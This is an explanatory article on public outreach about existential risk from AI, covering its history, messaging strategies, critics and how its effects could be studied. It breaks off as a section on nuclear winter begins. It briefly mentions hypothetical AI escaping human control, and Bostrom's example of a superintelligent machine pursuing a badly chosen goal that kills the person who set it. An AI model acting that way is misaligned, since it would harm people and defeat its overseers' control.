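# Science communication about existential risk from advanced technology: methods, credibility and effects on opinion

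## What public outreach on existential risk is and how it began

Some research institutes and campaign groups believe that advanced technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), could wipe out humanity or cripple it permanently. For more than twenty years they have tried to persuade people outside their field of this, at first mostly through books, lectures and open letters from well-known scientists, and lately also through documentaries and online video. Scientists disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, have signed a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. But most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 article in the Philadelphia Inquirer.

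The field's central term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of his examples is a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen goal. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover from it, and also a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan.

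Outreach is deliberate communication by an organisation to people outside its field, so a workshop for risk researchers does not count. One example is the first public lecture on existential risk by the founders of a Cambridge research centre, which the South China Morning Post reported on.

A public communicator explains research to a general audience, for example as a science presenter, author, film-maker or video creator. Communicators may not fully agree with the messages they present. Hank Green, known for the YouTube channel SciShow, made a paid post with ControlAI, a British campaign group, but told the Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

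Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them, as distinct from what they believe about it. An issue can have low salience even when many people believe it is serious. In 2023 a press release from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The two surveys asked different questions, and one person could consistently give both answers.

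### The deficit model and the dialogue model

Researchers who study science communication distinguish two views of what such outreach is for. In the deficit model, people misjudge scientific matters because they lack facts, which experts should supply. Much of the British work that followed the Royal Society's 1985 report *The Public Understanding of Science* rested on that assumption. In the dialogue model, people bring their own values, experience and questions to the subject, and experts have to engage with these and may have to change their own minds.

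Doubts about the deficit model grew partly out of disputes between scientists and the public. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached their hills in 1986. Government scientists told the farmers that restrictions on selling sheep would last a few weeks, but they lasted for years. The scientists had based their estimate on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay soils, while the soils of the Cumbrian uplands are acid and peaty. They also hadn't thought to ask the farmers, who knew a good deal about their land and how sheep graze on it. The farmers stopped trusting the advice, and more facts from the same scientists would hardly have restored that trust.

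Survey research gave the critics further support. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues pooled nearly 200 national surveys from 40 countries and found a weak positive link between people's knowledge of science and their attitudes towards it. In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that the Americans with the greatest scientific literacy and numeracy were the most divided over climate change, along the lines of their cultural values, rather than the most worried about it. Both results are correlations, and neither team tested how people respond to new information. The findings therefore count against the idea that ignorance explains most disagreement, but leave open whether facts can change opinions on an unfamiliar subject.

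Existential risk from AI is unfamiliar to many people, which makes the deficit model more plausible here than on climate change. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, reflects that model when he speaks of a "massive awareness gap with the public". Janet Oganah, who makes TikTok videos about AI, is closer to the dialogue model. She told the Inquirer that many people outside San Francisco may be starting to feel the effects of AI "in a completely different way", and she approaches the subject mainly through work and jobs. A lack of facts alone also does not easily explain why extinction has low salience among people who already half believe in it.

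### From the atomic scientists to the AI institutes

Scientists have organised to warn about technology they helped create since at least 1945, when scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists at the University of Chicago, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017). The first issues were mimeographed collections of articles. According to UChicago News, the editors then sought a wider audience with a designed cover. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project physicist, drew them a clock with its hands at seven minutes to midnight. She recalled in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* that the scientists "wanted to inform the public".

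The Doomsday Clock first appeared on the cover of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1947. Langsdorf placed the hands where she did because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The editors found it hard to get the tone right early on. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, they wrote that they did "not advise Americans that doomsday is near", only that Americans had reason for deep alarm. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board now sets the clock by judgement rather than calculation, and it weighs climate change and other threats alongside nuclear war. The latest setting is 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever.

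The organisations that lead outreach on AI are much younger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the oldest of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, its original goal was to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. By 2003 Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research to that. Yudkowsky became its best-known public voice.

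Bostrom's 2002 paper made a case for outreach. He called for more public awareness so that "constructive political debate about possible countermeasures becomes possible". Discussing pre-emptive action against dangerous nanotechnology, he added that without some public support, democracies would struggle to act before the danger had been visibly demonstrated, and that the demonstration might itself be an existential catastrophe. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It started with three years of funding and operated for nineteen years.

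The Oxford institute favoured "reaching out to relevant groups", among them publics, policymakers and entrepreneurs, as its former researcher Anders Sandberg recalled in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). It attracted attention easily, and staff often worried about getting too much, because media work took time and sometimes led to "cascades of misunderstanding"; one British tabloid ran a story of theirs under a headline about lazy robotic aliens in hibernation. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), which began as a chapter in a planned book on existential risk, brought the institute's ideas about AI to general readers. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg's list of the institute's failures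 includes neglect of university politics and clumsy messages to other parts of Oxford, but not publicity.

The Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. They drew openly on the university's scientific prestige. CSER's *About us* page quotes their aim of steering towards humanity's survival a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and of "the reputation built on its past and present scientific pre-eminence". Rees had already written a popular book on the subject, *Our Final Century?* (2003), in which he put the chance that civilisation would end this century as high as 50:50. The American edition was titled *Our Final Hour*, without the question mark (*CSER's 10 Year Anniversary*, 2021).

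Stephen Hawking and other well-known scientists were advising the Cambridge centre well before its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015. In May 2014 Hawking and two other advisers, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek in a public call for research on the risks of AI, as Moss (2014) reported on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty. In their article, the four scientists wrote that hardly anyone did serious research on these risks outside a few small nonprofit institutes. They named the Cambridge centre, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the new Future of Life Institute, and the Oxford institute quoted the passage on its own site. Three of the four scientists advised one of the institutes they named, and Tegmark had just helped to found another.

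The other body, the Future of Life Institute, opened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the same month, and Tallinn was again among its five founders. The actor Alan Alda chaired the discussion at the launch, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). Alda had spent over twenty years working on public understanding of science and had helped to found a centre for communicating science at Stony Brook University, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Alan Alda*. By January 2015 the actor Morgan Freeman sat on the institute's scientific advisory board with Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, according to The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015). The institute's *Morgan Freeman* also describes him as a science communicator and mentions the documentary series *Through the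 Wormhole*, which he narrates. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* also lists Rees and Bostrom as board members, so a small group of people lent their standing to several organisations at once.

An open letter signed by more than 150 scientists, academics and entrepreneurs prompted both news reports. The signatories asked for research to make AI beneficial, not for a ban. Such letters reached newspaper readers, but they served at least as much to show other researchers and funders that the subject was respectable.

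### The 2023 statement and the turn to the public

The best-known document of this kind appeared on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, the Center for AI Safety said that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI, and it put that danger in the same class as nuclear war and pandemics. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. Signatories from outside computing included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for work on nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from a nuclear war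 could cause.

The Center for AI Safety set out two aims in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*. The first was to use a short text to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, which they had found difficult. The second was to create common knowledge of how many experts shared the concern, so that each would know that the others knew. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave a plainer reason when he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

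The statement's brevity helped it attract so many signatories, but it also limits what can be inferred from their signatures. The single sentence gives no probability, date or remedy, so someone could sign it in good faith while thinking extinction very unlikely or a century away. For the same reason, the statement does not flatly contradict the experts who reject talk of imminent danger.

Between 2024 and 2026 the effort shifted from persuading elites to addressing the public. For about a decade, the Inquirer reported, wealthy technology donors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into nonprofits and grants meant to persuade elite institutions that the risk was serious. People from these programmes took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government, but the companies kept building more capable systems. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, had started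 the nonprofit Palisade Research to help policymakers understand how AI might escape human control. A couple of years later he decided that the field had plenty of research on the question but lacked people to explain it. MIRI, which wants all AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem, now says its priority is to "inform the world about the situation and what needs to be done".

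Staffing and methods also changed. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* listed a communications team of six and no celebrity advisers, though the institute, like ControlAI, also pays outside video creators. Some groups seek an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, while others want people to see that time may be short. They have also found allies, from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders, who do not necessarily share their worst fears. Some of the videos they back never mention extinction, and these may make viewers angrier about AI companies without changing their views on extinction risk.

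The turn to the public raises three questions: how organisations go about it, how much it harms their credibility and that of their scientists, and whether it changes anyone's opinion. The last is the hardest to settle, and each kind of study can answer only part of it. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different material before they answer. This isolates the effect of the material, but usually after one short exposure in an artificial setting. A before-and-after survey can follow the audience of a real talk or film, but it usually lacks a comparison group, and some respondents may change their answers to match what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Tests in which people pick the most and least compelling of several messages produce a ranking, but even the top-ranked message may persuade nobody. National polls track a whole country over years but cannot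 separate the effect of outreach from that of the news or of people's own experience with AI. Viewing figures measure only how many people an organisation reached.

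## The case for and against speaking to the public

Outreach that aims to change policy has to succeed at several steps. People have to come across the message (exposure), stay with it long enough to follow it (attention), find it convincing (belief), and care about the issue more than about most other problems (salience). Some of those people then have to act, such as by writing to a representative or changing their vote (action), and politicians have to respond with a law or a treaty (policy). Much of the argument over outreach on existential risk is about which step is weakest, and whether trying to improve one step can do damage at later ones.

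Psychologists have long described persuasion as a sequence of steps. In an early model, summarised by The Communication Initiative, a message must be noticed, understood and accepted. The social psychologist William McGuire later divided the process into twelve steps, starting with exposure. Separating the steps is useful because the same feature of a message can help at one step and hurt at another. For example, a frightening title may attract readers who then reject the argument. The American National Academies treat a change in belief as a possible precursor to a change in behaviour, and caution that the beliefs that matter differ between populations.

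Marketing researchers have found that some people buy a product before they form an attitude towards it. Similarly, a resident may sign a petition against a local data centre to protect her water supply and only later start to read about AI.

The figures in this calculation are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a video about extinction risk reaches five million people in Britain.

| Link | Invented rate | People left |
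|---|---|---|
| Exposure: the video plays on their screen | – | 5,000,000 |
| Attention: they watch long enough to hear the argument | 40% | 2,000,000 |
| Belief: they newly think the risk serious | 10% | 200,000 |
| Salience: they rank it among the country's main problems | 15% | 30,000 |
| Action: they write to their member of parliament | 5% | 1,500 |

Three viewers in every ten thousand write a letter, or a little over two letters for each of the 650 members of the House of Commons. The rates multiply, so doubling any one of them raises the total as much as doubling the audience. The table has no row for policy because politicians don't respond in proportion to the number of letters. Two letters per member probably change nothing, but 1,500 letters to one minister in the week of a vote might. The calculation also leaves out viewers who persuade their friends and viewers whom the video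 puts off.

Even a single survey can show the gap between belief and salience. In an older survey of American adults, quoted in *Effective AI Outreach*, 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within fifty years, yet 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. The essay presents this as a puzzle, arguing that at least 22 percent would be expected to worry a lot. But people can think a disaster is fairly likely within fifty years and still rarely think about it day to day, much as they rarely think about their own deaths.

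Whether public opinion changes policy is also in doubt. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who is new to the field, cites a study of nearly 1,800 policy questions in the United States, in which the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. The founder responds that money decides issues that get little public attention, but votes decide prominent ones. If so, majority support for regulation in a poll will do little to help campaigners until the issue starts to decide how people vote.

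### Stating the extinction risk plainly

MIRI wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most capable AI systems worldwide. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI names policymakers and their staff as its main audience, because they can pass the laws it wants. It also hopes to reach the general public, whom elected politicians want to please, and some of the policymakers' advisers, particularly those with experience in national security. It doesn't expect to convince most recognised AI experts and doesn't think it needs to. It still keeps up discussions with very technical readers, partly because it thinks only they can hold its arguments to a high standard.

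Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay well within the range of accepted opinion and save up credibility. MIRI rejected the advice, replying that many other organisations already take this approach, and that many of their staff privately agree with MIRI while giving the public a weaker message. It also thinks that audiences can tell when somebody is managing them. Most importantly, it argues that legislators compromise to pass laws, so if they see AI as an ordinary industry, they will trade away a bill's strongest provisions. MIRI believes that they will defend a drastic law only if they understand that the alternative would kill their own children.

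MIRI expects that it "may be discounted or uninvited in the short term" because of this strategy, but trusts that a reputation for straight talk will last longer than the rebuffs. In the meantime, it asks governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the agreements and controls they would need to halt dangerous AI work if they later decided to.

To reach newcomers, MIRI planned to combine social media and interviews, which people forget within days, with books and a website that would stay useful for years. Someone might hear a spokesperson on a talk show, look up the website, and subscribe to a newsletter. MIRI chose not to organise protests or build frightening demonstrations of AI. It also wanted a public face other than Yudkowsky, who already had little time to spare. MIRI acknowledged in its strategy that the effects of opinion pieces, podcasts and interviews are hard to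 measure, so it was trying all of them.

Nate Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so people who mention extinction as if it were shameful to believe in it invite dismissal. He was writing shortly before the 2025 release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, and he cites its endorsements as evidence that audiences are ready for a blunt message. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most of the famous people who received a cold email didn't answer, and most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Soares acknowledges that the sample is filtered. The endorsements show that some serious people will publicly support the claim, which matters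 for an organisation that expected to be shut out, but they are weak evidence of how ordinary readers would respond.

Soares also describes a disagreement that shows how hard it is to learn from politics alone. A friend of his helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. After the governor vetoed it, the friend concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had never understood the bill as a response to an extinction threat, since people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for safety reports. He concedes that the episode fitted both views.

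By candidly leading with near-certainty, MIRI also risks losing people who share much of its worry but reject its estimate. Its strategy hardly discusses this risk. In a reply to MIRI's post, one reader praised its honesty but disputed its substance. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 percent, against the more than 80 percent he attributed to several people at MIRI. Even a chance somewhat under 20 percent would be alarming. He also complained that the institute rarely makes predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe.

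### Leading with near-term harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, share the fear of catastrophe but think talking about it directly is the wrong way to build public pressure. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, and the others at Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want campaigns to start with jobs, children and relationships, and give three psychological reasons why messages about extinction fail.

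Warnings about AI face three psychological obstacles. The first is described by terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people anxious and lead them to defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people will actively dismiss a message like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles ten times grows about a thousandfold. Many AI scenarios depend on systems that help to build better systems, so readers who can't picture this compounding find the scenarios unrealistic. The third is that people engage more easily with information that relates to their own lives, and they have no experience of an AI takeover.

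Trippenbach and colleagues take this to suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging" with the message of existential risk, so spreading it more widely won't be enough.

The research cited for the claim that people reject messages about death doesn't establish it. One source is a set of experiments that Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues published in 1989. In the best known, judges who had been thinking about their own deaths set a much higher bail for a woman accused of prostitution than other judges did. That experiment measured how people punish those who break social rules, and none of the judges had to decide whether to believe a warning. There is also some doubt about terror management theory, which the experiments were designed to test. In 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants, had failed to reproduce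 one of its classic findings, although some of the theory's proponents dispute the analysis.

Research on frightening messages, if anything, suggests the opposite. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled more than a hundred papers on fear appeals and found that the appeals, on average, modestly shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. They worked better when they also told people what they could do. Most of the messages were about health, where people can stop smoking or get vaccinated, but a citizen has no such easy step to take against superintelligent AI. That may explain the weak response to extinction messages better than fear of death does. If so, campaigners could still talk about extinction but also give people something worthwhile to do.

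Two of the paper's own examples also fit poorly with its account of how audiences react to death. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the public searched heavily for news of teenagers who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and they recommend building on that concern, even though these stories are about death. They also count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success. They argue that the danger felt real to people in 1983, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima or remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That answers the objection about personal experience, but it doesn't explain why a film full of dying people didn't set off the defences that they say make audiences turn away.

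The other two reasons explain less than they seem to. Someone who has difficulty with exponential growth may think that dangerous AI is far off, but they can still believe that a machine much cleverer than people would be dangerous whenever it arrived. Trippenbach and colleagues define the self-reference effect as a tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself, which is different from caring about it or acting on it. They call their use of these theories "inferential" and say that they lack direct experimental evidence about AI. Their message test, in which extinction came last of six themes, supports the advice on what to lead with but can't show why extinction did badly.

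The advice also depends on whether public anger about jobs or chatbots leads to policies that help reduce catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues hope it will. They suggest that a scandal about chatbots and suicide might lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, which regulators could later use against catastrophic risks. They compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment". They admit that it might not happen, and that lawmakers could stop at age limits for chatbots.

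Some campaigners are more hopeful. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that people who worry about AI's present harms may well believe in its more serious risks too. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* is more doubtful, and finds little in common among striking Hollywood writers, residents opposed to a data centre and researchers who write about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress escapes human control. MIRI's strategy implies a stronger objection, that a law written for chatbots would not protect people from the existential risks of more advanced AI.

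*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites recent protests as evidence for near-term messages. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest march, in London in February 2026, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But signing a petition takes less effort than marching, and the town had a specific project it could stop. The march is also a poor measure of how many people extinction risk alone can draw, because PauseAI UK says it organised the event with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, and that the two groups were represented in equal numbers.

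### Working through experts and officials

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025 as AI safety groups were starting to look for mass support, argues that a campaign can win attention and still leave its sponsors worse off. Leicht thinks public opinion already helps these groups. That year the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, partly, he believes, because senators thought ordinary voters opposed the moratorium. He argues that if safety groups had spent the previous months building up that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturf, a paid imitation of a grassroots movement, and genuine public concern would have lost influence too.

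Leicht also doubts that a mass movement can adapt quickly enough. Useful policy depends on technical details that change quickly, and a campaign built a few years ago around a fixed limit on the computing power used to train a model would be unworkable now. Experts can change their demands in a month, but supporters who joined for a slogan may feel betrayed by the change, or may move to more popular causes, such as hostility to technology companies in general. When activists embarrass themselves, opponents will blame researchers too, especially if the same donors fund both. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but Leicht says this works only if the public can tell them apart.

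He relies mainly on reasoning and comparisons. One comparison is with the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different motives behind a single demand and could not easily transfer that support to anything else. He accepts public involvement but favours groups with a narrow constituency of their own, such as Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with legislation on sexual abuse imagery. People who think the quiet route has already failed can point out that AI companies carried on with their work during a decade of it.

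Polarisation worries people inside the campaigns as well. An advocate who wants to mobilise the public writes in *The current AI strategic landscape* that "if this becomes a left v right issue we’re in a lot of trouble", and adds that this is almost inevitably happening. The usual cautionary example is American climate policy, where one party's embrace of the cause helped turn the other against it. So far the coalition on AI has been unusually mixed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Ralph Nader and Glenn Beck, who agree on very little, recently endorsed the same declaration of AI policy priorities. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also endorsed it.

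A second danger is that publicity speeds up the technology. Warning the public that AI could become powerful enough to destroy humanity also tells investors and generals that it could become extremely powerful. For a long time, many at MIRI apparently thought it best to say little for this reason. They changed their minds once AI development had drawn so much energy and attention that silence could no longer help. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), and that Yudkowsky had played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed provoking a critic, but he was in a position to know why he helped found the company.

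Governments can draw the same lesson. Soares recounts that J.D. Vance, after reading the scenario *AI 2027*, was asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Some of Soares's friends concluded that Vance was set on a race, while Soares was encouraged that he took the danger seriously at all. Both may be right, since belief in the power of AI can lead to a treaty or to a larger budget, depending on how far a government trusts its rivals.

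In biology, the worry is that warnings will inform potential attackers. In 2011 Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Technical details, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, are the obvious example, but drawing attention to a weapon can be enough. In a 1999 memo later recovered from an al-Qaeda computer, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily they could be made. A general warning that an AI system might escape control is much less useful to a terrorist. An organisation could reasonably be blunt about AI and guarded about engineered pathogens, but it would still need to answer the race argument separately.

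### Leaving the claim alone

Some critics object to promoting claims of existential risk at all, whether in private or in public. In June 2023, an editorial in Nature urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called existential-risk narratives fearmongering and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

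Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender put the argument more fully in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They contrast these harms with "imaginary scenarios", which they say companies promote with research that outsiders can't check because the companies won't reveal their training data. They ask policymakers to rely on peer-reviewed work, including social science, about harm to actual people. In May 2026, UW Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* quoted Bender still arguing that "unsubstantiated claims of power" draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited labour.

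Hanna and Bender based their argument partly on the belief that AI systems could do little. They compared language models to giant Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives random answers to questions, and said the models had no ability to reason. They were writing about GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and the comparison is much less convincing now. But their complaints about secrecy, motive and misdirected attention don't depend on the comparison.

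The charge that warnings of existential risk serve the industry fits some speakers better than others. A chief executive who warns that his product may end the world is also advertising it. MIRI, which wants to shut the same companies down, has no such commercial motive, though its warnings may still advertise their products. A warning can be true even if the speaker profits from it, so a speaker's motive is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but it doesn't settle whether the warning is true.

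*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the industry leaders who signed the 2023 extinction statement believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut their data centres at once and hand control to governments. Soares made much the same complaint about SB 1047. He and these critics agree that a modest request undermines a claim of mortal danger, but they draw opposite lessons. But an executive can sincerely fear the technology and still keep developing it because he expects a rival to build it anyway.

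Critics who call warnings about extinction a distraction assume that attention is limited and that these warnings draw it away from other harms. Ethicists quoted in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* say that doomsday projections, and the reporters who invite them, do the public a disservice in this way. Brauner and Chan reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on present problems could help prevent extinction, so discussing one need not take attention from the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since run experiments on whether such warnings distract the public, which is a separate question from how legislators and journalists use their limited time.

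### How probable must a catastrophe be?

Huw Price, one of the founders of the Cambridge centre, replied to Nature within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*, written with Matthew Connelly. His fuller reply, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we should take it seriously.

Price puts the heavier burden of proof on those who want to set the subject aside, even when they are experts, because one kind of mistake would do far more harm than the other. If warnings about AI turn out to be wrong, society has wasted effort, but if dismissals turn out to be wrong, everyone may die. Emergency rooms reason similarly when they treat many patients as possible heart attack cases who turn out to be fine, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts lean the other way and let some guilty people go free rather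 than convict the innocent. Price thinks Nature's editors could not possibly have had the certainty they needed to dismiss the subject.

Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could destroy the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million ends in disaster. A one-in-ten-million chance that eight billion people will die amounts to 800 expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number killed), and a one percent chance amounts to 80 million.

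The comparison with aviation is inexact. The aviation figure is a risk per flight, and people take tens of millions of flights a year, but nobody has said what the equivalent unit would be for AI. The figure is also a standard for operating something hazardous, whereas Price uses it to argue about when a hazard should be taken seriously. The standard for raising a hazard with the general public might be different again. Experts can look into a remote danger with little effect on anyone else, but a publicity campaign takes up attention that other problems need, and it may bring on the race or the polarisation feared by people who prefer to avoid publicity.

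Price considers the objection that his rule would forbid everything. If there is no limit to the stakes people can claim, a stranger could demand your wallet by threatening an absurdly large disaster, and you would have to hand it over however little you believed him. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price replies that we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Critics like Hanna and Bender would dispute those probabilities. They think the numbers have no scientific basis, and that multiplying them by eight billion people doesn't make them more reliable.

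Under Price's rule, someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one percent can't call open discussion irresponsible merely because the catastrophe probably won't happen. The rule doesn't establish how likely the catastrophe is, but to justify silence, critics would have to argue that the chance is many thousands of times smaller than one percent, or that discussion itself does harm. Nature's editors made a version of the second argument, which can be tested against evidence in a way that the probability of extinction can't.

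### What a study could check

If MIRI's approach is right, people who read a blunt warning will end up more convinced, and more willing to support a halt, than people who read a softened one. Researchers could randomly assign readers one of the two versions, ask for their views, and ask again some months later. They would also have to measure how many people finish each version, since a blunt one might persuade those who finish it but make the rest stop reading. Testing MIRI's bet on its reputation would take longer, because researchers would have to track whether officials who first turned its staff away later invited them back.

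Advocates of near-term messages predict that messages about jobs or children will produce more action than messages about extinction. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the British research group Social Change Lab sought money for survey experiments to test this kind of prediction, with eight conditions each. Field trials can also observe what people do outside a survey. In *Tell don’t ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion to test ways of promoting local engagement among more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. A similar trial on AI could count petition signatures. Testing the spillover theory requires a longer follow-up. If the theory is right, people who joined a campaign about chatbots should later support safeguards against catastrophe more often than similar people whom nobody recruited.

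If fear of death explains why a message about extinction does poorly, a message in which humanity permanently loses control but nobody dies should do better. If the extinction message instead improves when a practical step is added, helplessness was probably the problem.

If Leicht is right, legislative staff should give less weight to letters when they learn that a safety donor paid for the campaign behind them. Researchers could test this by randomly varying whether staff receive that information. If the race argument is right, some readers of an extinction warning, particularly officials, will want their country to build the technology faster. Researchers couldn't responsibly run the equivalent experiment on dangerous biology, so the evidence there will have to come from past cases.

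If critics are right that warnings of extinction distract the public, people who read about extinction should care less about near-term harms or support fewer rules against them. The critics' claim that these warnings serve as advertising is just as easy to test. If it is true, people who hear an AI executive warn of extinction should think more highly of what the company's products can do, and perhaps be more interested in owning its shares.

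## Earlier campaigns on nuclear war and climate change

Campaigners who warn about AI often point to earlier warnings that seem to have worked. Trippenbach and colleagues list the television film *The Day After* (1983) and Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) among films that drew public attention to an issue and mobilised people. Carl Sagan's 1983 campaign on nuclear winter is a closer parallel to warnings about AI, because scientists ran it themselves and thought nuclear winter might threaten the whole human species.

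A single case can show that something is possible. *The Day After*, for example, held a huge audience although nearly all its main characters died. But the film's effect is hard to isolate, because within a few months of its broadcast in 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and new American missiles arrived in Western Europe, and a large protest movement against nuclear weapons already existed. Historians can check whether a supposed cause came before its effect, look for papers that show what officials were thinking when they made a decision, and consult surveys from the time. These methods don't correct for the way people choose their examples, because campaigners remember the warnings followed by a change they wanted and forget the ones followed by no change.

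### Nuclear winter

Until the early 1980s, studies of nuclear war dealt mainly with blast, heat and radioactive fallout. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests would also fill the air with smoke. Five American scientists, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, then calculated how the smoke would affect the climate. Their paper is known as TTAPS, after the initials of their surnames.

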